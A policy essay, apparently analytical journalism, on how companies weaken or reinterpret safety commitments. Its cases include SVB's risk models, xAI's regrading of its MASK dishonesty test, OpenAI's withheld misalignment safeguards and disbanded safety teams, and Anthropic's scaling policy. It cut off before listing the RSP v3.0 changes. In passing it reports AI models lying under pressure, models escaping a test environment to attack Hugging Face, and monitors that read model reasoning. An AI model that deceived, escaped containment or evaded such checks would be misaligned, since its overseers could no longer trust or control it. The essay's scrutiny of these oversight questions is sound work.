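### Smith & Wesson and the cost of going first

In early 2000 Smith & Wesson, America's largest handgun maker, was facing lawsuits from cities that blamed the industry for gun violence. On 17 March its chief executive, Ed Shultz, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration. The company promised to fit locks to its guns, to spend 2% of its revenue on developing guns that only an authorised user could fire, and to sell only through dealers who followed a code of conduct. The code required dealers, among other things, to wait for a completed background check before every sale. In return, the federal government and some cities agreed to drop the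 company from their lawsuits or not to sue it.

The National Rifle Association accused Smith & Wesson of surrender, and gun owners and dealers began a boycott. Dealers also objected on practical grounds, because the code covered every gun they sold, including other makers' guns. Glock had considered a similar agreement but did not sign one. Smith & Wesson temporarily closed two factories, and Shultz left within the year.

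In May 2001 Smith & Wesson's British owner, Tomkins, sold the company to Saf-T-Hammer, a small Arizona firm that made gun locks, for $15 million and the assumption of $30 million in debt. Tomkins had paid about $112 million for it in 1987. Lawsuits and a weak handgun market probably contributed to the loss in value, along with the gun owners' boycott.

Smith & Wesson's new owner let most of the agreement lapse, and George W. Bush's administration did not enforce it. The text provided for enforcement in court and a commission to oversee it, but enforcement depended on a government that wanted it, and that government had left office in January 2001. In 2005 Congress gave gunmakers broad protection from the kind of lawsuits that had been the main reason for signing. One part that survived was the internal lock, which Smith & Wesson, whose new owner was in the lock business, went on to build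 into many of its revolvers.

The boycott worked because buyers who disliked the agreement could easily get a similar pistol from another maker. If all the large makers had signed, most of those buyers would have had no alternative, and each company would have lost far fewer sales. Twitter's advertisers also had alternatives, but they punished the company for removing safeguards because they didn't want their names beside slurs. Many gun buyers, by contrast, saw the agreement as an attack on their rights.

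### Corrections and retreats

Some of the rules that Musk and Zuckerberg inherited or wrote had done harm. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid was man-made. It stopped that May, as President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to look further into whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter, and Facebook limited the story's spread while waiting for a fact-check. Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that Facebook should not have limited the story. In these cases people applied the rules deliberately and suppressed things that others were entitled to discuss.

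The case for Google's change is that elected governments should decide which weapons a democracy needs. This is a serious argument about weapons, and the war in Ukraine strengthened it, but it does much less to explain why Google also dropped the line on surveillance. The new wording about international law partly overlaps with what was removed, but it no longer rules out any particular product.

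Meta's filters were removing too many innocent posts, and raising the confidence threshold for removal was a suitable remedy. Ending the fact-checking programme could not reduce wrongful removals, because fact-checkers did not remove posts. Zuckerberg accused the fact-checkers of bias. Meta could have tested that claim by asking people with different politics to review a sample of the ratings, but it offered no such evidence when it ended the programme.

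The timing of Meta's announcement is weaker evidence of a political motive than it appears, because a company can pick a convenient moment to fix a real fault. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in early December 2024 that the company's error rates were too high. That was a month before the announcement, though also a month after the election. If Meta had also loosened rules in ways that the new administration disliked, that would be stronger evidence that it was fixing a real fault.

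Twitter's Covid policy may have been the easiest of these safeguards to end for an honest reason. By November 2022 most Americans had some immunity from vaccines or infection, and Twitter could reasonably have said that the emergency the policy was written for had passed. But it gave no such reason, and it left the policy's original goals on the same page as the line cancelling it.

Meta could still find out how much of its change was a correction. It already has people label random samples of views to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. If they also labelled those samples under the rules of December 2024, the company would know how much more formerly banned material its users now see. Publishing that figure beside the number of wrongful removals would let outsiders weigh the change's benefits against its harms.

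## Safeguards kept on paper while the test is changed

Meta announced its looser speech rules, so outsiders could see that they had changed. Outsiders have a harder time seeing a change when a company reinterprets a safeguard, keeping its wording and changing only the test, model or reading behind it.

Changing a test is harder to notice than removing a safeguard because nothing goes missing. An inspector at Bhopal could have noticed that the temperature alarm was disconnected. An inspector who compares a bank's reported risk with its limit will find the bank in compliance whether it reduced the risk or only recalculated it. To tell the difference, she would have to examine the model and know which assumptions had changed since last year. Tests and models also need updating, so whoever changes one can usually offer a technical reason, and the reason may be true.

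### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life sciences companies, and grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. Its customers deposited the venture capital they had raised, mostly in accounts too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. The bank put most of the money into long-term securities, which was risky because they lose value when interest rates rise, while depositors can withdraw their money at any time.

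To guard against this, SVB had internal limits on how much it could lose in the long run if interest rates rose. The limits were based on the economic value of equity, which is the value of everything a bank owns minus the value of everything it owes. The bank estimated how far this value would fall if rates rose by a given amount, and the limits set the largest estimated fall it would allow.

SVB had breached its long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mentions a report that showed a breach in the last quarter of 2021. In April 2022, a month after the Federal Reserve began raising rates, SVB's managers changed their assumption about how long deposits would stay, which lowered the measured risk. The reviewers called the new assumption "counterintuitive"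 and concluded that managers had changed it to fix the breach rather than reduce the risk itself.

An invented bank shows how this works. It owns $100 billion of bonds and owes depositors $90 billion, and the other $10 billion belongs to its shareholders. A customer who leaves money in a low-interest account is lending to the bank cheaply, and a cheap loan is worth more to the borrower when rates are high. The longer the bank assumes its deposits will stay, the more of the loss on its bonds this benefit cancels out:

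loss ≈ rise in rates × (bonds × life of bonds − deposits × assumed life of deposits)

Here "life" means roughly the average number of years until the money comes due. Suppose the bonds have a life of four years and rates rise by two percentage points:

| Assumed life of deposits | Calculated loss | Share of shareholders' $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.02 × (400 − 180) = $4.4 billion | 44% |
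| 3 years | 0.02 × (400 − 270) = $2.6 billion | 26% |
| 0 (everyone withdraws at once) | 0.02 × 400 = $8 billion | 80% |

If the limit is 30%, adding one year to the assumption moves the bank from breach to compliance, even though it still owns the same bonds and owes its customers the same amount.

The assumption that deposits will stay for a long time has some basis, since many people keep the same account for decades. SVB also supported its change with a study by a consultant and its own staff. But about two-thirds of the bank's assets had arrived within two years, so the study had little history to draw on, and rising rates were giving customers a reason to move their money somewhere that paid more.

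Over the same period, SVB removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. This made the bank's real position worse, while the new assumption made its reported position look better. The Federal Reserve attributes both decisions to a focus on short-term profit. Senior managers' pay depended on earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk, so they stood to gain from the profits but would bear only a small share of the losses from a collapse.

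Managers made a second test easier to pass. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own stress tests of whether it could meet heavy withdrawals. It began arranging more sources of cash, but it also switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests.

Few people were in a position to object. Laura Izurieta stepped down as chief risk officer at the end of April 2022, and the post stayed empty for about eight months. The new deposit assumption dates from the same month, so the vacancy can't explain it, but for most of the year the bank had no chief risk officer to question it. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, the bank's supervisors at the Federal Reserve found weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they raised them only as advice and kept rating the area satisfactory. In November 2022 they issued a formal finding that the bank's simulations were "not reliable", and they planned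 a downgrade but never finished it.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities, would book a $1.8 billion loss, and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, together about 85% of all deposits. California's banking regulator closed the bank that day.

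The new deposit assumption probably didn't cause the collapse, since the bank had tolerated breaches for years and might have ignored this one too. But the change removed a warning while managers could still have sold bonds or kept their hedges. Outsiders had little chance of noticing because most American banks' disclosures focused on earnings and left out the economic value of equity, as *Hear no EVE, see no EVE* pointed out after the failure.

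### xAI's limit on lying

AI developers write most of their own tests and decide for themselves what the results mean. Elon Musk's company xAI set an unusually clear limit using MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be advantageous and records its answer, then separately asks what it believes and compares the two. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

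In a risk management framework dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) gave a dishonesty rate below 50% as its criterion for deployment. Grok 4 met it with a rate of 43%, helped by a standing instruction to be honest. Six days after the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which the company released anyway.

xAI's defence was that the model was meant for coding and that few people would use it as a general assistant, so the score raised no serious concern. It also suggested that the model's safety training might be partly responsible, because that training taught it to answer anything without clear criminal intent. There is something to the first point, since xAI ran MASK without the software that programmers normally use with the model. But on an earlier page of the same card, xAI explained that it was running these tests because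 people could use the model for general chat.

The framework had an escape clause for cases where the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. xAI could have invoked it and set out those benefits, but the card mentions neither the clause nor the limit. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has campaigned on these disputes, but her argument is sound, because a programmer who can't trust an agent's account of what it did has to check everything. The defence is weak, and the release looks more like a breach of the limit than a new reading of it.

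The coding argument also doesn't apply to Grok 4 Fast, which is a general-purpose model. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off.

In December 2025, in a framework written to comply with California's new AI safety law, SB 53, xAI (2025) repeated the limit in the same words. Then it began changing the test:

| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate |
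|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | "Modified version" of MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives no account of the modification, and sets the new model's 27% beside the 43% from Grok 4's original card as evidence of greater honesty. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is more open about the next change: the company no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. By then the limit itself had gone. In a framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, two weeks before that card, xAI (2026) replaced the number with an overall judgement of whether risks are "acceptable".

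Regrading the test was reasonable in principle, because playing a role isn't lying. Even *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a harsh critique of the original framework, says MASK had almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophically misaligned model. xAI has also built a more suitable test for coding agents, which checks whether they claim to have done work they didn't do. The company's argument that MASK was the wrong measure would have been much stronger if it had introduced that test in August 2025 and held Grok Code Fast 1 to it.

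### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's dispute is over the wording of a rule. The company's frontier safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, rates how capable a model is in several dangerous fields and links safeguards to each rating. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI added protections against misuse, such as automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced features.

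The Midas Project complained that a second group of protections was missing, the misalignment safeguards meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

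OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy. A model that loses track of a long task is less likely to carry out a harmful plan of its own, however good it is at hacking. Outside evidence comes from the security firm Irregular, whose *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3-Codex finished none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios and repeatedly failed to keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next.

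But OpenAI had no established test for long-range autonomy, the condition it was relying on. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) classed it as a research category for which the company was still developing threat models and evaluations. In 2026 the company still had only indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. Its description of the model also suggests that the model does have long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) advertises "long-running tasks" and credits the model with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons".

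The company also applied two standards of proof in one decision. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was that capable, which was commendably cautious. But it treated the model as lacking autonomy because the model had not demonstrated any. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would have had trouble ruling autonomy out without a definitive test, and the safeguards would have been due.

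OpenAI's defence is therefore reasonable about the likely danger but weak on procedure. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have amended it before the release instead of explaining it in the release's safety report. Six months later, OpenAI was treating misalignment as more urgent, after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach an even higher cyber rating. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes both. OpenAI then added monitors to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions. These later precautions don't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the same treatment.

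### Google's Deep Think update

The dispute over Google concerns which model an evaluation covers. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The quotation comes from Gallagher, whose account is the main source for this dispute.

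The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run "additional safety evaluations", which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which is plausible given the timing.

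The first reply is weak even if it was accurate. Google's promise depends on how much performance improves, and giving the same model more time to think can improve its performance a great deal. Deep Think's rise from about 45% in its previous version to 85% is material, although comparing it with ordinary Gemini 3 Pro exaggerates the jump. The second reply is better. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, so a high score is no sign that a model can help build a weapon, and Google may well have checked for dangerous abilities privately and found nothing. Nobody outside Google could confirm that, because the company did not publish the results when it launched the update.

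### Telling a correction from a convenient change

Timing is the easiest sign to check. A company that changes a test before it knows the result can't be doing so to escape that result. SVB changed its assumption after a breach, and xAI and OpenAI explained their readings in the documents that accompanied the releases. Late timing isn't conclusive, because a failure also leads people to look closely at a test, and they may find that it really is too sensitive.

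The direction of a change is further evidence of whether it is honest. Suppose that half of all changes to a test are honest and half are made for the company's convenience. If honest changes lower the measured risk half the time and convenient ones always do, then two-thirds of the changes that lower it are convenient. A change that raises the measured risk goes against the company's interest, so it deserves more trust. For example, when OpenAI tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons, it raises the measured risk by counting a refusal to answer as a success, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

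A test change that could delay safeguards may still have a legitimate purpose, though. OpenAI has also dropped trivial tasks from its hacking tests, which tends to lower a model's score and could delay a High rating. This looks like honest maintenance, because OpenAI has published a dated list of such changes, with reasons for some of them, and GPT-5.3-Codex crossed the threshold anyway.

It also matters whether the person who approves a change gains from the result. SVB's managers chose the assumption that brought them back within their limit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which supported the company's judgement on autonomy, is a real check but an internal one. Such groups can face heavy pressure even when everyone means well, as Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, has acknowledged about his own company. Approval from a reviewer who loses nothing if the release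 is late would be more convincing.

Finally, a company correcting a bad test has no reason to hide the old result. xAI deserves credit for publishing the 71.9%, because there would have been no dispute without it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the policies of twelve developers and found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They concluded that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons. They also found that all twelve were poor at defining how much risk they would accept, often using words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. A numerical limit at least lets outsiders notice when a company fails to meet it.

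A company that changes a test can run the old and new versions side by side for a while, which serves the same purpose as a change log. xAI could grade Grok 4.5's answers to the MASK questions under both sets of rules, and regrade Grok 4's as well. Readers would then know how much of the fall from 43% to 0.67% came from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading.

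## What happens to the people who object

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a company has changed a test, because they saw the old result. What they can do about it depends on whether they have the power to speak, to leave or to block the change.

People who are unhappy with an organisation can complain to those who run it or leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, but they no longer hear the complaint once that person has gone. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries.

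Blocking means stopping a decision, or at least delaying it until someone answers the objection. It matters most because speaking up and leaving are effective only if someone else acts. Robbie Miller proposed a sound remedy in his email to Uber's executives, but he couldn't keep the cars off the road while they considered it. If he could have, they would have had to persuade him before running the cars.

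Few employees of AI companies can block a decision they object to. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends which protections a model needs, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute, which grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), urges OpenAI to end that arrangement. The institute also found it unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. A committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI can delay a release, but its members are directors, not the staff who run the tests. Companies have a reason to limit vetoes, since an over-cautious reviewer could delay a useful product on weak evidence.

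### OpenAI's safety teams

Since 2024 OpenAI has broken up three teams that worked on safety or on the company's mission, and perhaps a fourth:

| Team | Job | Ended | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI systems smarter than people | May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for human-level AI | October 2024 | The chief economist's group and other teams |
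| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | February 2026 | Members moved to other roles |
| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks and designing protections | July 2026 (OpenAI denies it) | Separate leads for each kind of risk |

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it became a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year (an invented rate), the share would fall to under 7% after one year and about 2% after two. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got even the promised amount and that managers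 repeatedly turned down its requests.

Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work, then left three months later for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

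OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended when its head, Miles Brundage, chose to leave. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for human-level AI, and that the world wasn't either. But he said he was leaving mainly because he wanted more freedom to publish and to work on industry-wide problems, and he still recommended OpenAI as a place to work. The company said it supported his decision.

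The end of Mission Alignment was a smaller loss than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had set up the team in September 2024 to communicate the company's goals, according to Dataconomy, and it had only six or seven members, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Some reports credited it with research on making AI follow human intent in high-stakes situations, apparently taking that description from a job advertisement for a different team. OpenAI called the change routine. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and said he would study how the world will change in response to AI.

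Preparedness had a much more important job. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement quoted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two accounts describe much the same structure but differ on whether it counts as a team.

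Constantin objects that under the new structure, no single team has the whole picture. Jain's role partly answers this, but a head of safety has many other things to watch. The timing also looked bad, because weeks earlier OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* pointed out that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI's pause in August suggests that it could still stop work under the new arrangement.

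Staff turnover may matter more than the organisation chart. New managers can be just as committed, but they are less likely to know why the company adopted a rule. Dylan Scandinaro had led Preparedness only since February, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI had also lost head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Achiam. Sandhini Agarwal, who had run the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July.

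### The case for spreading safety staff around

OpenAI's reason for breaking up Superalignment resembles Facebook's for dispersing its Civic Integrity team, and it has some merit. A safety specialist who works beside the engineers hears about a risky design while it is still easy to change, whereas a separate team may see the product only at the end, when any objection means delaying the launch. Having a separate team can also lead other employees to treat safety as someone else's job. And testing whether a model could help make a virus takes quite different skills from testing whether it could hack into a bank.

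The main danger is that a specialist in a product team may answer to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. But specialists can work in a product team while a head of safety decides their pay and promotion. The arrangement OpenAI describes for Preparedness keeps at least the leads under the head of safety.

Superalignment was a poor candidate for this treatment. The team worked on problems with models that did not exist yet, so no product team had much reason to use its computing power on them. Research of that kind needs its own budget, so promising it a share of computing power was sensible. The promise would have been harder to neglect if OpenAI had published how much the team used each quarter.

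### The price of speaking after leaving

For years, OpenAI's exit papers asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He said this was most of his family's wealth.

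The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024, the same week that Leike explained his resignation. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat to people's shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also released most former employees from their promises, except where the company had made a matching promise to them.

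In June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements the following month. According to CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements were illegal.

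In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute called Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Meta was enforcing the agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces $50,000 for each breach. Meta calls the book false and defamatory. She had signed the agreement when she left, and the book is about the company's general conduct, so the case is only indirect evidence of how Meta would treat an AI researcher who raised a safety concern, though researchers there who are thinking of speaking out will know what happened to her.

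The same index scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points. Anthropic and Google scored 9, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0 on whether the policy says that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety reports. All nine companies scored 0 on checking for retaliation in the year after an investigation. The scores rest partly on companies' own survey answers, so they are better evidence of what companies promise than of how they behave.

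### What the law protects

American law has mostly protected workers who report lawbreaking. That was little use to the people who signed the 2024 letter, which said, in a passage quoted by the legal research group LawAI, that many of the risks they feared "are not yet regulated". California changed this in part with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A federal bill sponsored by Senator Chuck Grassley, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further:

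| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| Dangers they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage | A substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
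| Lawbreaking they may report | Violations of SB 53 itself | Violations of federal law connected with AI |

SB 53 also requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, with monthly updates to the person who complained. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who comes across a danger outside her own job may not be covered. A company that moves a safety researcher to other work might therefore remove that person's protection, probably without meaning to.

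The California law does more to protect employees who report that a company is breaking its safety commitments than those who object when it removes them. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a covered employee can safely report that the company is ignoring one. If the company rewrites the framework before dropping a safety feature, the employee has no violation to report and must show a catastrophic danger to be protected.

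The federal bill offers reinstatement and double back pay, and would stop companies from using contracts to waive its protections. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to pass it but list several gaps. The bill does not clearly cover shares an employee has yet to earn, which can be worth far more than salary. It leaves out researchers at outside organisations who test models before release. Companies could also easily use the condition about an appropriate response as a defence, since almost any response might count.

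Retaliation is hard to prove under any of these rules. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies discriminating, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the federal bill, an employee would only have to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the report, unless the employer can prove otherwise. That would help honest objectors but also make it harder to dismiss someone for real misconduct soon after a complaint.

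The Senate bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate then failed to bring its defence bill to the floor in a 50–46 vote, as the watchdog group POGO noted in September. Any bill not passed by early January lapses when the current Congress ends.

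Other federal proposals could affect California's protections. A draft called the Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower provisions but would override some state AI laws, according to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that three newer bills on advanced AI would leave stronger state laws in place.

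There is no well-known case of anyone using SB 53's whistleblower clause. The closest may be a suit filed in a California court in June 2026, described in Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The engineer claims that xAI fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its Grok chatbot, including about discriminatory bias. Bias alone would fall well short of SB 53's threshold for danger.

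### Do departures protect safety?

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in a single week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that a company holding people's most private conversations would be tempted to exploit them. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see the conversations.

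Hitzig's resignation was more useful to outsiders than Sharma's because she criticised a particular product and suggested other ways to pay for it. Sharma named no safeguard that Anthropic had weakened, so a regulator or journalist who took him seriously had little to investigate.

Kokotajlo's case is the best evidence that leaving can help. His refusal to sign helped end OpenAI's exit terms within weeks, and LawAI credits the controversy with helping to persuade lawmakers that new protections were needed. When Leike left, the public learned that his team was short of computing power despite OpenAI's well-known promise to provide it. People who leave can also continue their work elsewhere, and a group who had left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021.

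The Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams both ended when their leaders, Leike and Brundage, resigned. This suggests that a departure can give a company a convenient moment to close a team. But Leike may also have left because his team was already finished in practice, since he had been losing arguments for months.

Departures also change who is left to argue. Suppose 20 people advise on releases, and 11 of them think standards are slipping. If four of the 11 resign and nobody replaces them, the worried group falls from a majority to seven out of 16. The public may learn something from the four who left, but the next release will face less opposition inside the company.

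Resigning makes the most sense for someone who has specific information to make public and can no longer get the company to listen. Someone who can still change a decision usually does more good by staying, and someone with the power to block one gives up a lot of influence by resigning.

The most effective use of exit at OpenAI was a threat to leave, which staff used to reverse a decision by the board. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, and they threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days. Brundage signed early, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the firing. The letter is weak evidence of staff views on safety because the board had explained the firing so poorly. At least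 one signatory later had second thoughts. The threat worked because OpenAI could not have run without those employees. The Superalignment team could not have made as strong a threat, because ChatGPT would have kept running without it.

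## Promises to pause AI development, and how they were withdrawn

A safety researcher who wants to stop a release has a better chance if the company promised in advance to stop. Several AI developers have made pause commitments, which are promises to halt the training or release of models if the required protections aren't ready. By July 2026, at least four of them had weakened or withdrawn theirs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left the fullest record because it published every version of its policy and its reasons for most of the changes.

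### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It was the first frontier safety framework, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. Anthropic based it on if-then commitments, which required specific protections to be in place if a model reached a specific capability.

Anthropic grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, named after laboratory biosafety levels. Its models in 2023 needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 was for more dangerous models, such as one that could substantially help somebody make a biological weapon. ASL-3 called for filters against dangerous requests and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them later.

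These commitments implied a pause, since a company without the required protections would have to stop. Anthropic later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, traces how the clause grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, so an ordinary careless competitor was now enough. If Anthropic used the clause, it would also have to put serious effort into asking the US government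 to regulate.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy before 2026, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records:

- In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stronger protections automatically, only more tests.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have tests ready for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below.
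- In May 2025 it took sophisticated insiders off the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It put ASL-3 into effect for the first time that same month.

Anthropic had a reason for each change. For example, testing every three months was forcing its staff to rush, and few employees were capable of stealing a model. Anthropic also made one important change that strengthened its commitments, though the overall sequence looks like a gradual weakening. From October 2024, it had to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

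The if-then mechanism also worked the one time it was really tested. In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell whether its new model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it applied the ASL-3 protections anyway. The company later said the protections had been feasible at a reasonable cost.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. These are the main differences:

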